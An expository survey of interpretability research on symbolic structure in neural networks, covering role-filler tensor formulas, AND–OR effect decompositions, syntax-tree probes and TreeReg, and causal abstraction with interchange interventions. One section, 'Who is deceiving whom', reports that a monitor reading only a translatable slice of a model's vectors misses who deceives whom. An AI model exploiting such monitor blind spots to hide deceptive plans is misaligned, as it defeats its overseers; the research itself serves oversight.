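Their first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. One half compresses the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and the other half writes the reversed list from that vector. They trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every test list correctly. They tried five role schemes.

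| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles | Correct answers with the formula's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | second from the left and third from the right | 21 | at least 99.98% in every copy |
| From the right | third from the right | 6 | nearly as many |
| From the left | second from the left | 6 | far fewer |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 | fewer than with both directions |
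| Bag of words | present | 1 | few |

Positions from the right matter most here because the answer starts with the last letter. The neighbour scheme did worse than the two-way scheme despite having 35 times as many roles, so a large number of adjustable vectors is not enough for a good fit.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list of letters, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With two-way positions, average accuracy was above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was 0.973, for a transformer that had to reverse lists using only one vector. The bag-of-words scheme, which ignores order, fitted poorly every time.

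It fitted much better when they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the input order doesn't matter. DISCOVER therefore doesn't find strong positional structure in every network that handles lists.

### Whole sentences in a full stop

A language model produces a separate vector for every token, so McCoy and colleagues needed to find one that represents a whole sentence. They chose the full stop's vector, since the full stop is the first token whose vector can depend on the complete sentence. For each of seven open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from this vector.

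For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, whether it was given the model's vectors or the formula's vectors, which used only three roles (subject, verb and object). For lists of three to five nouns, the formula's vectors worked about as well as the model's when the roles were two-way positions.

Surprisingly, when the sentences were more complicated, the decoder reconstructed 96% of them from the formula's vectors but only 71% from the model's own, in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model represents the structure approximately and with noise, and that the formula makes it exact. That is plausible, but the formula also receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore a word that the model's vector has partly lost.

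Two-way positions also fitted these vectors better than grammatical roles did, even when the decoder had to write out a parse of the sentence. The full stop may be a poor place to look for grammar, since other methods find syntax trees in the vectors of individual words.

The formula also fits language models less closely than its success with decoders suggests. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same kind of formula to simple sentences. It explained over 90% of the variation in models designed to produce sentence vectors, but for language models they report only that it explained at least 60%. The unexplained variation could be noise or information that these tests don't require.

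### Replacing the input of GPT-OSS

A newly trained decoder shows what information a vector contains, but not whether the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS on six tasks from four domains: arithmetic, logic (syllogisms), code (predicting what a short Python program returns) and language (turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or questions). In all 25 layers, they kept the model's vectors for the fixed instructions but replaced those for the rest of the input with the formula's vectors, so GPT-OSS had to use these to answer.

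Under the best role scheme, each token's vector describes that token and all earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" contains "The", "spy" and "helped", each with a role that combines its own grammatical position with that of "helped". Schemes with only one word per vector did worse. With the best scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task.

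These figures compare numbers of correct answers, so they are not fidelity scores. The difference matters most for the syllogisms, because GPT-OSS solved only 76% of them.

### Moving a word by changing its role

The formula also predicts how to edit a vector. To turn the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into the vector for "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", one subtracts the product of "clever" and the subject-adjective role, and adds the product of "clever" and the object-adjective role. If GPT-OSS uses this structure, it should respond after this edit as it would to the second sentence.

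*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced such edits, called constituent surgery. McCoy and colleagues tried 100 edits of each of 31 types on GPT-OSS, with an average success rate of 90.3%. The adjective edits in the table move the word in the opposite direction from the "clever" example.

| Edit | Example | Success |
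|---|---|---|
| Replace a number | −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Call a different function | alter(x) becomes change(x) | 95% |
| Move a letter to another Python list | from x to y | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | "The economists stopped the polite tourists" becomes "The polite economists stopped the tourists" | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | "near the lawyer" | 89.2% |
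| Move a relative clause from object to subject | "who the lawyer advised" | 95.8% |

Editing a word's own vectors was usually enough to replace the word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well without also editing the vectors of other tokens, so information about structure seems to be more spread out across tokens than information about individual words.

An edit might work only because it moves a word a certain number of places. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences such as these:

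- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both kinds of sentence, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical roles differ. Edits worked 94–100% of the time on the kind of sentence they were meant for, and 0–61% of the time on the other kind. GPT-OSS is therefore sensitive to grammatical roles, although linear position also seems to matter for some edits, given the higher success rates among the swapped ones.

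These results are good evidence of causal faithfulness, because the formula predicts the effects of changing one part of the network's internal state. Zhang and McCoy found something similar with activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. They replaced the copied vector with one calculated from the formula, and the effects in three language models were almost identical to those of ordinary patching.

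### Pairs the formula never saw

The formula is flexible enough to fit a network that stores a separate vector for every combination, so a good fit alone doesn't rule that out. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting it. For instance, they might fit the formula to lists with C in several positions but never third, then test whether it predicts the vector for a list with C third. It can do so only if the network encodes C and "third" consistently across combinations.

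Suppose a list contains n unseen pairs. Without consistent binding, the best strategy is to place the familiar letters correctly and guess the order of the rest, which succeeds with probability 1/n!. For five unseen pairs, that is 1/120, or 0.8%. In trials with three language models, the formula was correct on 86–90% of such inputs.

This success depended on a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions for its filler and role vectors. Without it, accuracy on the same inputs was zero. A control makes it unlikely that the penalty creates the consistency it is meant to detect. McCoy and colleagues built one network whose codes were tensor products and another with an unrelated random vector for each pair. The formula generalised well on the first and failed completely on the second.

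GPT-OSS also did much better than guessing on every task except arithmetic. In preliminary trials with two unseen pairs, its accuracy was 94% for syllogisms and about 100% for code and the language tasks, but 43% for arithmetic, where guessing gives 50%.

Consistent vectors don't guarantee consistent behaviour. Earlier studies found that networks trained on a word only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop consistent vectors only for the combinations of word and role in its training data.

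### Who is deceiving whom

Binding matters for reading a model's plans. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, but only the first is a reason to worry about the model. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested a proposed monitoring method that translates a small part of a model's internal vectors into words.

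The study gave three language models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and trained probes to tell who did what to whom. Probes on the complete vector at the end of the sentence were 97.5–98.9% accurate. Probes on only the part of the vector that the method can translate into words were 57.3–58.7% accurate, slightly worse than probes on a random part of the same size. A monitor that uses only the translatable part could therefore detect the concepts but miss who has which role.

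The probes also failed on pairs of people that were not in their training data. The role-filler formula suggests one reason. Swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the sum by

(f_doctor − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient),

which depends on the two people as well as on the roles. A linear probe that has learned this difference for one pair has no reason to work for another. That doesn't explain why the probes did worse than chance on new pairs, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to their experimental set-up.

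### Where the roles come from

McCoy and colleagues supplied the role scheme in all of their experiments. They could do this because their inputs followed templates and a simple program could have solved every task, whereas ordinary text has no predefined list of roles.

McCoy and colleagues also warn that a rich scheme can fit a simpler code. If a network records positions only from the left, the two-way scheme can still fit it by giving the same vector to all roles with the same left position. A good fit with the two-way scheme therefore doesn't prove that a network records positions from both ends. The formula also covers all the major rival schemes for encoding symbols in vectors, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses. A good fit also doesn't explain how the network computes its vectors, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that any network multiplies fillers by roles.

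Soulos and colleagues had already shown that roles can be learned. They studied a network trained on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands into actions, so that "jump opposite left" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump". A second network read each command and assigned its words to 50 unnamed roles, with a penalty that discouraged blending several roles for one word. Given the resulting vectors, the original network got 94.83% of commands right, compared with 44% for the best hand-made role scheme.

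People still had to interpret the roles. Soulos and colleagues found, for example, that role 30 belonged only to the word "and", and that role 17 appeared only in commands containing "after". They wrote rules that predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of test commands.

The method found much less role-and-filler structure in four older networks that encode ordinary sentences. For one of them, InferSent, the error with learned roles was only 7% lower than with a bag of words, and for another, Skip-thought, it was 5% higher. The 2018 paper also suggested that the usual training tasks for such networks may not require them to learn robust structure.

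### Building the structure in

Other researchers have built tensor products into networks, usually to help them handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the structures DISCOVER finds could guide such designs. Their control experiment used a small example of such a network, with one half fixed as a tensor product code with random vectors and only the other half trained to copy lists. It copied over 99% correctly, but so did the network with an unrelated vector for each role-filler pair, so copying familiar combinations is too easy to show whether the built-in structure helps.

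McCoy and colleagues use their formula only to describe trained networks, but in principle it could also be a supervision target. The squared distance between a network's vectors and the vectors the formula gives is a graded measure of disagreement, so it could serve as D in the term μ · D without the smoothing that rules and programs usually need. It is not yet known whether this would improve behaviour on new combinations.

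### Networks as sums of ANDs and ORs

A group in Shanghai describes symbolic structure in networks quite differently. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, ignore the internal vectors and look at how one output changes when they mask parts of one input. They write the output as a sum of effects:

- An AND effect counts if every word in a certain set is present.
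- An OR effect counts if at least one word in the set is present.

Suppose a network scores how positive a review is, and gives 0 for "not" alone, −2 for "bad" alone and +1 for "not bad". Two AND effects add up to these scores, with −2 applying when "bad" is present and +3 when "not" and "bad" are both present.

With ten words, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masked versions of the input. AND effects alone can reproduce any set of outputs, even those of an untrained network, because there is one possible effect for each version. The informative result is therefore that few effects matter. Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers, language models and a network that recognises 3D shapes. The average number of large effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of as many as 2,048. The 100 largest effects predicted the outputs for all masked versions with an R² of 0.997.

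They trace this sparsity to two conditions on the network's average output when k parts of the input are visible:

- **Monotonicity:** the average rises as k increases.
- **Smoothness:** the size of each step changes only a little from one k to the next.

Parity (whether the number of ones is odd) violates both, because the output alternates between 0 and 1 as the number of ones increases. Representing the parity of n bits with AND effects alone requires all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of bits.

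The two conditions don't guarantee sparsity by themselves. The number of large effects is at most M/(ηε), where M is a total calculated from the averages, ε is the threshold for a large effect, and η measures how little the positive and negative effects cancel out. If they cancel almost completely, η is close to zero and the limit is too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues measured η instead of deriving it, and found it above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image classifiers.

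### Choosing between the two accounts

Both accounts could be true of the same network. The role-filler formula describes internal vectors across many inputs, while the AND–OR sum describes one output for one input. The sum doesn't address the binding problem, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" each get a separate list of effects and the definition doesn't specify how the two lists should be related. Zhang and colleagues accept that other descriptions are possible and present theirs as a way of viewing a network's function.

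A fair comparison of the AND–OR and role-filler accounts would require a task on which both make predictions. One could fit both to the same language model and sentences, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and test them on sentences in which words have swapped roles. The AND–OR account would first need a rule for carrying effects over to a rearranged sentence, and the role-filler account would need a way to represent masked words.

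Editing internal vectors would be a stricter test of mechanism. So far, only the role-filler formula predicts the results of such edits, because the AND–OR effects are properties of the whole network and have no specific location in it.

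## Syntax trees as a reading of a language model and as a training signal

A role such as "subject" often belongs to a phrase rather than a single word. In "red apples fell", the subject is "red apples". A syntax tree records which words form such phrases, and linguists draw it in two main ways:

- **Constituency tree:** words form phrases, and phrases form larger phrases, as in ((red apples) fell).
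- **Dependency tree:** a line joins each word to the word it depends on, here "red" to "apples" and "apples" to "fell".

Researchers have extracted syntax trees from language models and also trained the models to match such trees. Shikhar Murty and Christopher Manning of Stanford University worked on both, in each case treating a phrase as a group of words that a network processes mostly independently of the words around it.

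### Trees as distances between words

An older method looks for dependency trees, in which the distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one edge from "was" because it is the subject of "was". "Store" is four edges from "was", although it comes directly before "was" in the sentence. Given all the distances, one can reconstruct the tree by joining every pair of words at distance one.

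Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in ELMo and BERT, two early language models. Their structural probe is a matrix B, which they trained on sentences with known trees so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of lines between words i and j,

where hᵢ is the network's vector for word i. On new sentences, Hewitt and Manning recovered 79.8% of the lines from the smaller version of BERT and 82.5% from the larger one. The method failed on the simpler vectors they used as baselines.

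But the probe was trained on many correct trees, so it might have learned to parse by itself, from vectors that did little more than identify the words. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) notes that a syntactic probe differs from an ordinary parser mainly in how the researcher intends to use it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "apples" might always have label 17, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them. For trees, the control task attaches each word to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence, with a random choice that stays the same for that word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.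 These are their results for ELMo:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Lines in the tree | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Lines in the tree | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer found real trees more accurately than the bilinear probe, but it learned the nonsense trees even better, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, which is most like the bilinear one.

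Control tasks are still in use, but selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because words are easier to identify from first-layer vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

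### Trees without a trained probe

In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) search for trees without training a probe. If a network built up a sentence strictly from smaller phrases to larger ones, its vector for "red apples" would be the same in every sentence. They therefore compute two vectors for each phrase, one with the whole sentence visible and one with the attention heads blocked from reading anything outside the phrase. A smaller distance between the two means that the phrase's vector depends less on context. They choose the tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance and call it the network's tree projection.

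Suppose that in "red apples fell" the distance is 0.2 for each single word, 0.1 for "red apples" and 0.5 for "apples fell". The whole sentence has no context, so its distance is 0.

- ((red apples) fell) has a total of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.
- (red (apples fell)) has a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

The first tree is better. Murty and colleagues measure tree-likeness as the average total over all trees minus the total of the best one, here 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. They use this difference because a network that ignored context completely would have a total of 0 for every tree, so a low total alone doesn't show that one tree fits better than the others.

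A ten-word sentence has 4,862 possible binary trees but only 55 phrases. The program calculates the 55 distances, picks the best place to split the sentence, then splits each part the same way. This greedy search is fast but can miss the best tree.

Murty and colleagues also prove that the best tree-structured imitation of the network has an error no greater than the total distance of the best trees. This is because a large enough tree-structured network could output exactly the context-free vector for each phrase, and its error would then equal that total. A good imitation therefore exists whenever the total is low, and may exist even when it is high.

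They trained small transformers on three tasks: translating artificial English sentences into logical formulas (COGS), carrying out nested instructions on lists (M-PCFGSET), and turning questions about US geography into database queries (GeoQuery). Seven of the eight networks became more tree-like during training. On the first two tasks, their trees also moved closer to the correct ones. A supervised probe levelled off early and missed much of this gradual change.

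The trees also provide some evidence of how the networks work. In six of the eight networks, adding noise to another word in the same phrase changed a word's vector more than adding noise to an equally distant word outside the phrase. With random trees, there was little difference.

Tree-likeness also helped predict generalisation. Murty and colleagues saved many snapshots of networks during training on COGS and GeoQuery, and tested each on familiar sentences and on new combinations of structures. Both the tree score and agreement with the correct trees correlated more strongly with success on the new combinations than accuracy on familiar sentences did. This is useful for choosing between snapshots that do equally well on familiar sentences. The correlation doesn't show that tree-like processing caused the success, since all these measures tend to rise together as training continues.

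Agreement with the correct trees was modest in absolute terms. The table compares the F1 scores for the brackets with those of two baselines that do not use the network.

| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Always branching to the right | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

Trees that always branch to the right, as in (red (apples fell)), did better than the projections on two of the three tasks. Murty and colleagues also used the correct trees to choose the layer at which to start blocking attention, which gave the projections some advantage. When they trained networks only to fill in missing words, which is closer to how language models learn, the projected trees did not become more similar to the correct ones. The data sets were small, so these results may not hold for large models.

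### TreeReg: brackets as a penalty

Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, turn the same idea into a training signal, TreeReg. Running the model again for every phrase would be too slow, so they use vectors that the model computes anyway. A language model reads from left to right, and they take the vector at a phrase's last word to represent the phrase. The independence score of the phrase from word i to word j is

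SCIN(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖,

where orth(x, y) is what remains of x after removing the part that points along y. For vectors of length 1, each term is the sine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The score is high if the phrase's vector has little in common with the vector just before the phrase, and the next word's vector has little in common with the phrase's.

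In "he is very happy now", a parser brackets the middle as (is (very happy)). TreeReg adds up the scores of the two parts for each possible split. Suppose "is" and "very happy" score 2.2 together, while "is very" and "happy" score 1.6. The penalty is

ln(e^2.2 + e^1.6) − 2.2 = 0.44.

If the scores were swapped, the penalty would be 1.04. Training therefore raises the score of the parser's split relative to the alternatives. The total loss is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word plus a constant times the sum of the penalties for all the phrases. This second term is μ · D from the first section.

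Nandi and colleagues usually apply the penalty to about a quarter of the attention heads in one layer, once every five or ten training steps. Applying it every ten steps adds about 25% to the training time. The finished model has the same architecture and runs at the same speed as one trained without the penalty.

The trees come from automatic parsers, which are themselves learned models and make mistakes. The Berkeley Neural Parser, which supplied some of the trees, has an F1 score of 94.7 on hand-annotated news text and 87.7 on a collection of questions. One can also read trees back out of a trained model by choosing the splits with the highest scores. A 16-layer model trained on automatically parsed news scored 88.4 on the hand-annotated news and 91.6 on the questions, where it did better than the Berkeley parser.

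### What the trees improved

Nandi and colleagues compared models trained with and without TreeReg. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. SyntaxGym compares the probabilities a model gives to particular words in different sentences. Lower perplexity is better. Each cell gives the result without TreeReg, then with it.

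| Model and training text | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity, familiar text | Perplexity, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, news | 72.2 → 74.8 | 71.9 → 80.0 | 21.6 → 22.3 | 49.1 → 44.6 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia | 71.0 → 72.5 | 69.4 → 73.7 | 17.5 → 17.8 | 331.5 → 411.1 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia and some news | 71.5 → 74.1 | 67.2 → 76.7 | 18.3 → 19.7 | 53.2 → 50.8 |
| Sheared Llama 1.3B, further training on news | 80.7 → 81.9 | 83.9 → 85.5 | 9.24 → 9.41 | 15.2 → 14.3 |

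The syntactic scores rose every time, but predictions on text like the training data got slightly worse. The Penn Treebank was the out-of-distribution test, but it consists of news, so it was a mild test for models trained on news. Perplexity on it fell in three cases but rose by 24% when GPT-2 was trained only on Wikipedia and the trees came from news sentences. Nandi and colleagues suspect that the model's vectors for news text were too poorly trained to encode the trees.

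TreeReg also reduced the amount of data needed. The 16-layer TreeReg model trained on half of the news text scored 4.4 points higher on SyntaxGym than the ordinary model trained on all of it. Parsing only 1% of the text was enough for some improvement.

The largest gains came on small artificial tasks. In one, a four-layer model had to turn "my raven that doesn't sleep does change" into "does my raven that doesn't sleep change?", which requires moving the main clause's verb rather than the first verb. Average accuracy over four runs was 42.1% without TreeReg and 99.6% with it.

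TreeReg also helped on an adversarial test of inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nandi and colleagues fine-tuned Sheared Llama on a large collection of sentence pairs, then tested it on MoNLI, which contains pairs with negation. For example, "The man does not own a dog" follows from "The man does not own a mammal", but not the other way round. Accuracy on MoNLI fell from 50.3% to 1.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 43.5% after fine-tuning with TreeReg. MoNLI uses only two of the three answers, so the ordinary fine-tuned model must have learned a rule that is almost always wrong there. TreeReg largely prevented this, but 43.5% is still worse than guessing between the two answers, so the result doesn't show that the model understood negation.

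In a control with random brackets, the 16-layer model scored 71.8 on SyntaxGym, the same as without TreeReg, so the whole gain there depended on the correct trees. It scored 73.4 on BLiMP, so nearly half of the BLiMP gain came from the penalty itself. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports a similar control for models that write out a tree along with the sentence. These models did clearly worse on syntax when every tree branched only to the left or only to the right.

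The gains were smallest for Sheared Llama, the largest model in these experiments. Nandi and colleagues suggest that its earlier training is hard to undo. The model also had less to gain, because transformers can learn hierarchical rules from ordinary text without trees, as *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) discusses. The method needs a good parser, which many languages lack.

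### Do models use the trees?

The tree structure in a TreeReg model comes from its TreeReg training. In the ordinary 16-layer model, the average independence score was 0.66 for phrases and 0.65 for other groups of words, so by this measure it had almost no tree structure. With TreeReg, the averages were 1.29 and 0.98.

In the TreeReg model, agreement with the parser's trees rose from near chance in the first layer to a peak in layer 12, where the penalty applied, and fell back to near chance by layer 16. Nandi and colleagues conclude that the last layers use the trees to predict the next word. The control with random brackets supports this indirectly, but the researchers did not overwrite the vectors in layer 12 to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

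The best recent evidence gives little sign that ordinary language models with more accurate syntax trees are better at grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes and two other kinds of syntactic probe on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, then checked whether models with more accurate trees scored higher on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. None of the three probes was a statistically significant predictor of overall scores. Two of them predicted scores on one of the 13 grammatical topics, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. But a control probe that had learned only word meanings also predicted scores on one of the other topics, so a single match may well be a coincidence.

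To choose "the keys to the cabinet are" over "the keys to the cabinet is", a model should need the line in the syntax tree that joins "keys" to the verb. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on four difficult sets of such sentences. On three of them, for most models, whether the model found the relevant line matched whether it chose the right sentence in only 40–60% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

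A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of a model's grammatical ability. But the models may still use trees. If all 32 encode them about equally well, the differences in their grammar scores must come from something else. The probes may also be testing for the wrong trees. Linguists disagree about how to draw them, and *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison in which BERT and ELMo matched one dependency scheme better than another in most languages. Tree projections avoid this problem by considering every binary tree, but Murty and colleagues tested them only on small networks.

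Interventions test more directly whether a model uses its trees. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy that altered the information a syntactic probe had found. The models' answers sometimes changed as expected, but not consistently across models or probes.

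## Causal models as explanations and as training targets

Overwriting part of a network is informative only if a researcher can predict what should happen next. A causal model supplies the prediction. It consists of variables and a rule for each variable that calculates its value from the values of others. A causal model that adds three numbers a, b and c might use two rules:

- S = a + b
- output = S + c

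An intervention on the model sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of the variable's rule. Setting S to 9 when c is 3 gives an output of 12, whatever a and b are.

A causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if parts of the network can be mapped to the model's variables so that interventions on the two agree. Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the model's variables must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the model.

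### Interchange interventions

To set S to 9 inside a network, one has to know which internal numbers stand for 9. An interchange intervention copies them from a run in which S should be 9:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S should be 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), for which S should be 9. Record the part of the network that supposedly holds S.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite that part with the recorded values.
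4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

If the output is still 6, that part has no effect. If the output is 15, which is the sum of the source input, the part carries both S and c. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the causal model give the same output after the intervention. The number of pairs is the square of the number of inputs, so researchers usually test a random sample.

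### Directions instead of neurons

The part that holds S need not be a neuron. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = S + c and h₂ = S − c, and outputs h₁.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Base with h₂ from the source | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Base with the average of h₁ and h₂ from the source | 12 | 6 | 12 |

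Swapping either neuron gives the wrong answer. But the average of the two neurons is S, and half their difference is c. Replacing the average and keeping the difference gives 12, so S corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden vectors.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a way to find such directions. It rotates the hidden vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the causal model's, while the network's weights stay fixed. Earlier methods had to try one group of neurons after another.

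One test used a network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false. The search found directions for the two comparisons with an interchange accuracy of 100%. It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word. The variable in that test was whether one of the differing words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

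Unlike the comparisons in the first network, the entailment variable could be split into separate representations of the two words, so the model was storing the pair rather than the relation between them. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has already computed a variable at that point, since it may only be storing the values needed to compute it.

### How Alpaca checks a price

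In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learns how many rotated coordinates each variable needs. They gave Alpaca a price and asked it to answer yes only if the price lay between two limits, such as 2.00 and 8.00 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

All four causal models compared here solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone can't distinguish them. The table shows the best interchange accuracy at any layer and position in the prompt, and the approximate accuracy with a random rotation.

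| What the variables hold | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| Both limits together, as one range | 72% | 60% |

Suppose the base prompt has limits of 2.00 and 8.00 and a price of 1.00, so the answer is no. If the price in the source prompt is above that prompt's lower limit, inserting "above the lower limit" into the base run should change the answer to yes, because 1.00 is also below 8.00. Such swaps usually worked in Alpaca. Causal models with a midpoint or a range did only slightly better than a random rotation.

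The mapping also worked on new prompts. Wu and colleagues learned it with limits of 5.49 and 8.49, where its accuracy was 94%. With limits of 2.51 and 5.51, its accuracy was 95%. In other tests, accuracy was 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, accuracy was still 71%, which suggests that Alpaca makes similar checks even when its final answer is wrong.

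Wu and colleagues caution that a causal model with an accuracy of 100% would be correct, but might not be the only correct one. A low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the variables may have a non-linear encoding that a rotation can't find.

### Training a network to pass the test

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which uses the same test as a loss. Before training, the researcher chooses which part of the network should hold S. The program then swaps that part between two runs and penalises the network if its output isn't 12. If the researcher chooses h₁ in the network above, the network's output after the swap is 15, so training pushes the network towards an arrangement such as h₁ = S, h₂ = c and an output of h₁ + h₂.

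This is the term μ · D again, but D now measures disagreement after interventions. Each update changes the weights in both runs, so the network learns both to write S into the chosen place and to read it from there. If the loss falls to zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network under the chosen mapping.

A network can give all the right answers and still fail interchange tests. One small network in the paper computed "and" correctly on all four possible inputs but passed only 26 of the 32 tests. After a single training step, it passed all 32 and its answers were still correct.

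The largest gains came on a task with four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The causal model has a variable for each digit and a rule for following the pointer. The training set left out certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, and the test set contained those combinations.

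| Training | Correct answers on the test set | Interchange accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus predicting each digit from its part of the network | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Extra examples made by swapping images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, plus predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

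Most of this gain came from moving digits between positions. When the researchers swapped internal values only between matching positions, test accuracy was 0.1%. Swapping the images themselves also exposes the network to digits in new positions, and intervening on internal values added only about three points to the accuracy this achieved.

The effect of interventions is clearer in a language task, where the network had to decide how two sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. Training on extra examples made its answers perfect, but its interchange accuracy stayed very low, which means it reached those answers without the intended mechanism. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracies close to 100%, as long as the variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later.

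Results were weaker on a task in which a network follows commands to walk to an object on a grid. For objects of a size that had not appeared in that kind of command, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 65.7%, and to 74.8% when the network also had to predict intermediate values. For routes in a new direction, accuracy rose from zero to 0.3%, and to 14.7% when the network also predicted those values.

The researcher has to supply both the causal model and the mapping. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes and points out that different mappings can give different results.

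### Distillation with interventions

The causal model can also be another network. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) compresses the 12-layer BERT into students with three or six layers. It adds to the usual distillation requirements that the student must also respond like the teacher after an interchange intervention.

For example, suppose the teacher predicts "pizza" for "I ate some ___" after some of its internal vectors are replaced with those from a run on "The water ___ solid". If the student predicts "salad" after a matching swap, training moves its prediction towards the teacher's.

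| Student | Perplexity | GLUE (language understanding) | SQuAD (question answering, F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, ordinary distillation | 29.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| Three layers, with interventions | 24.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
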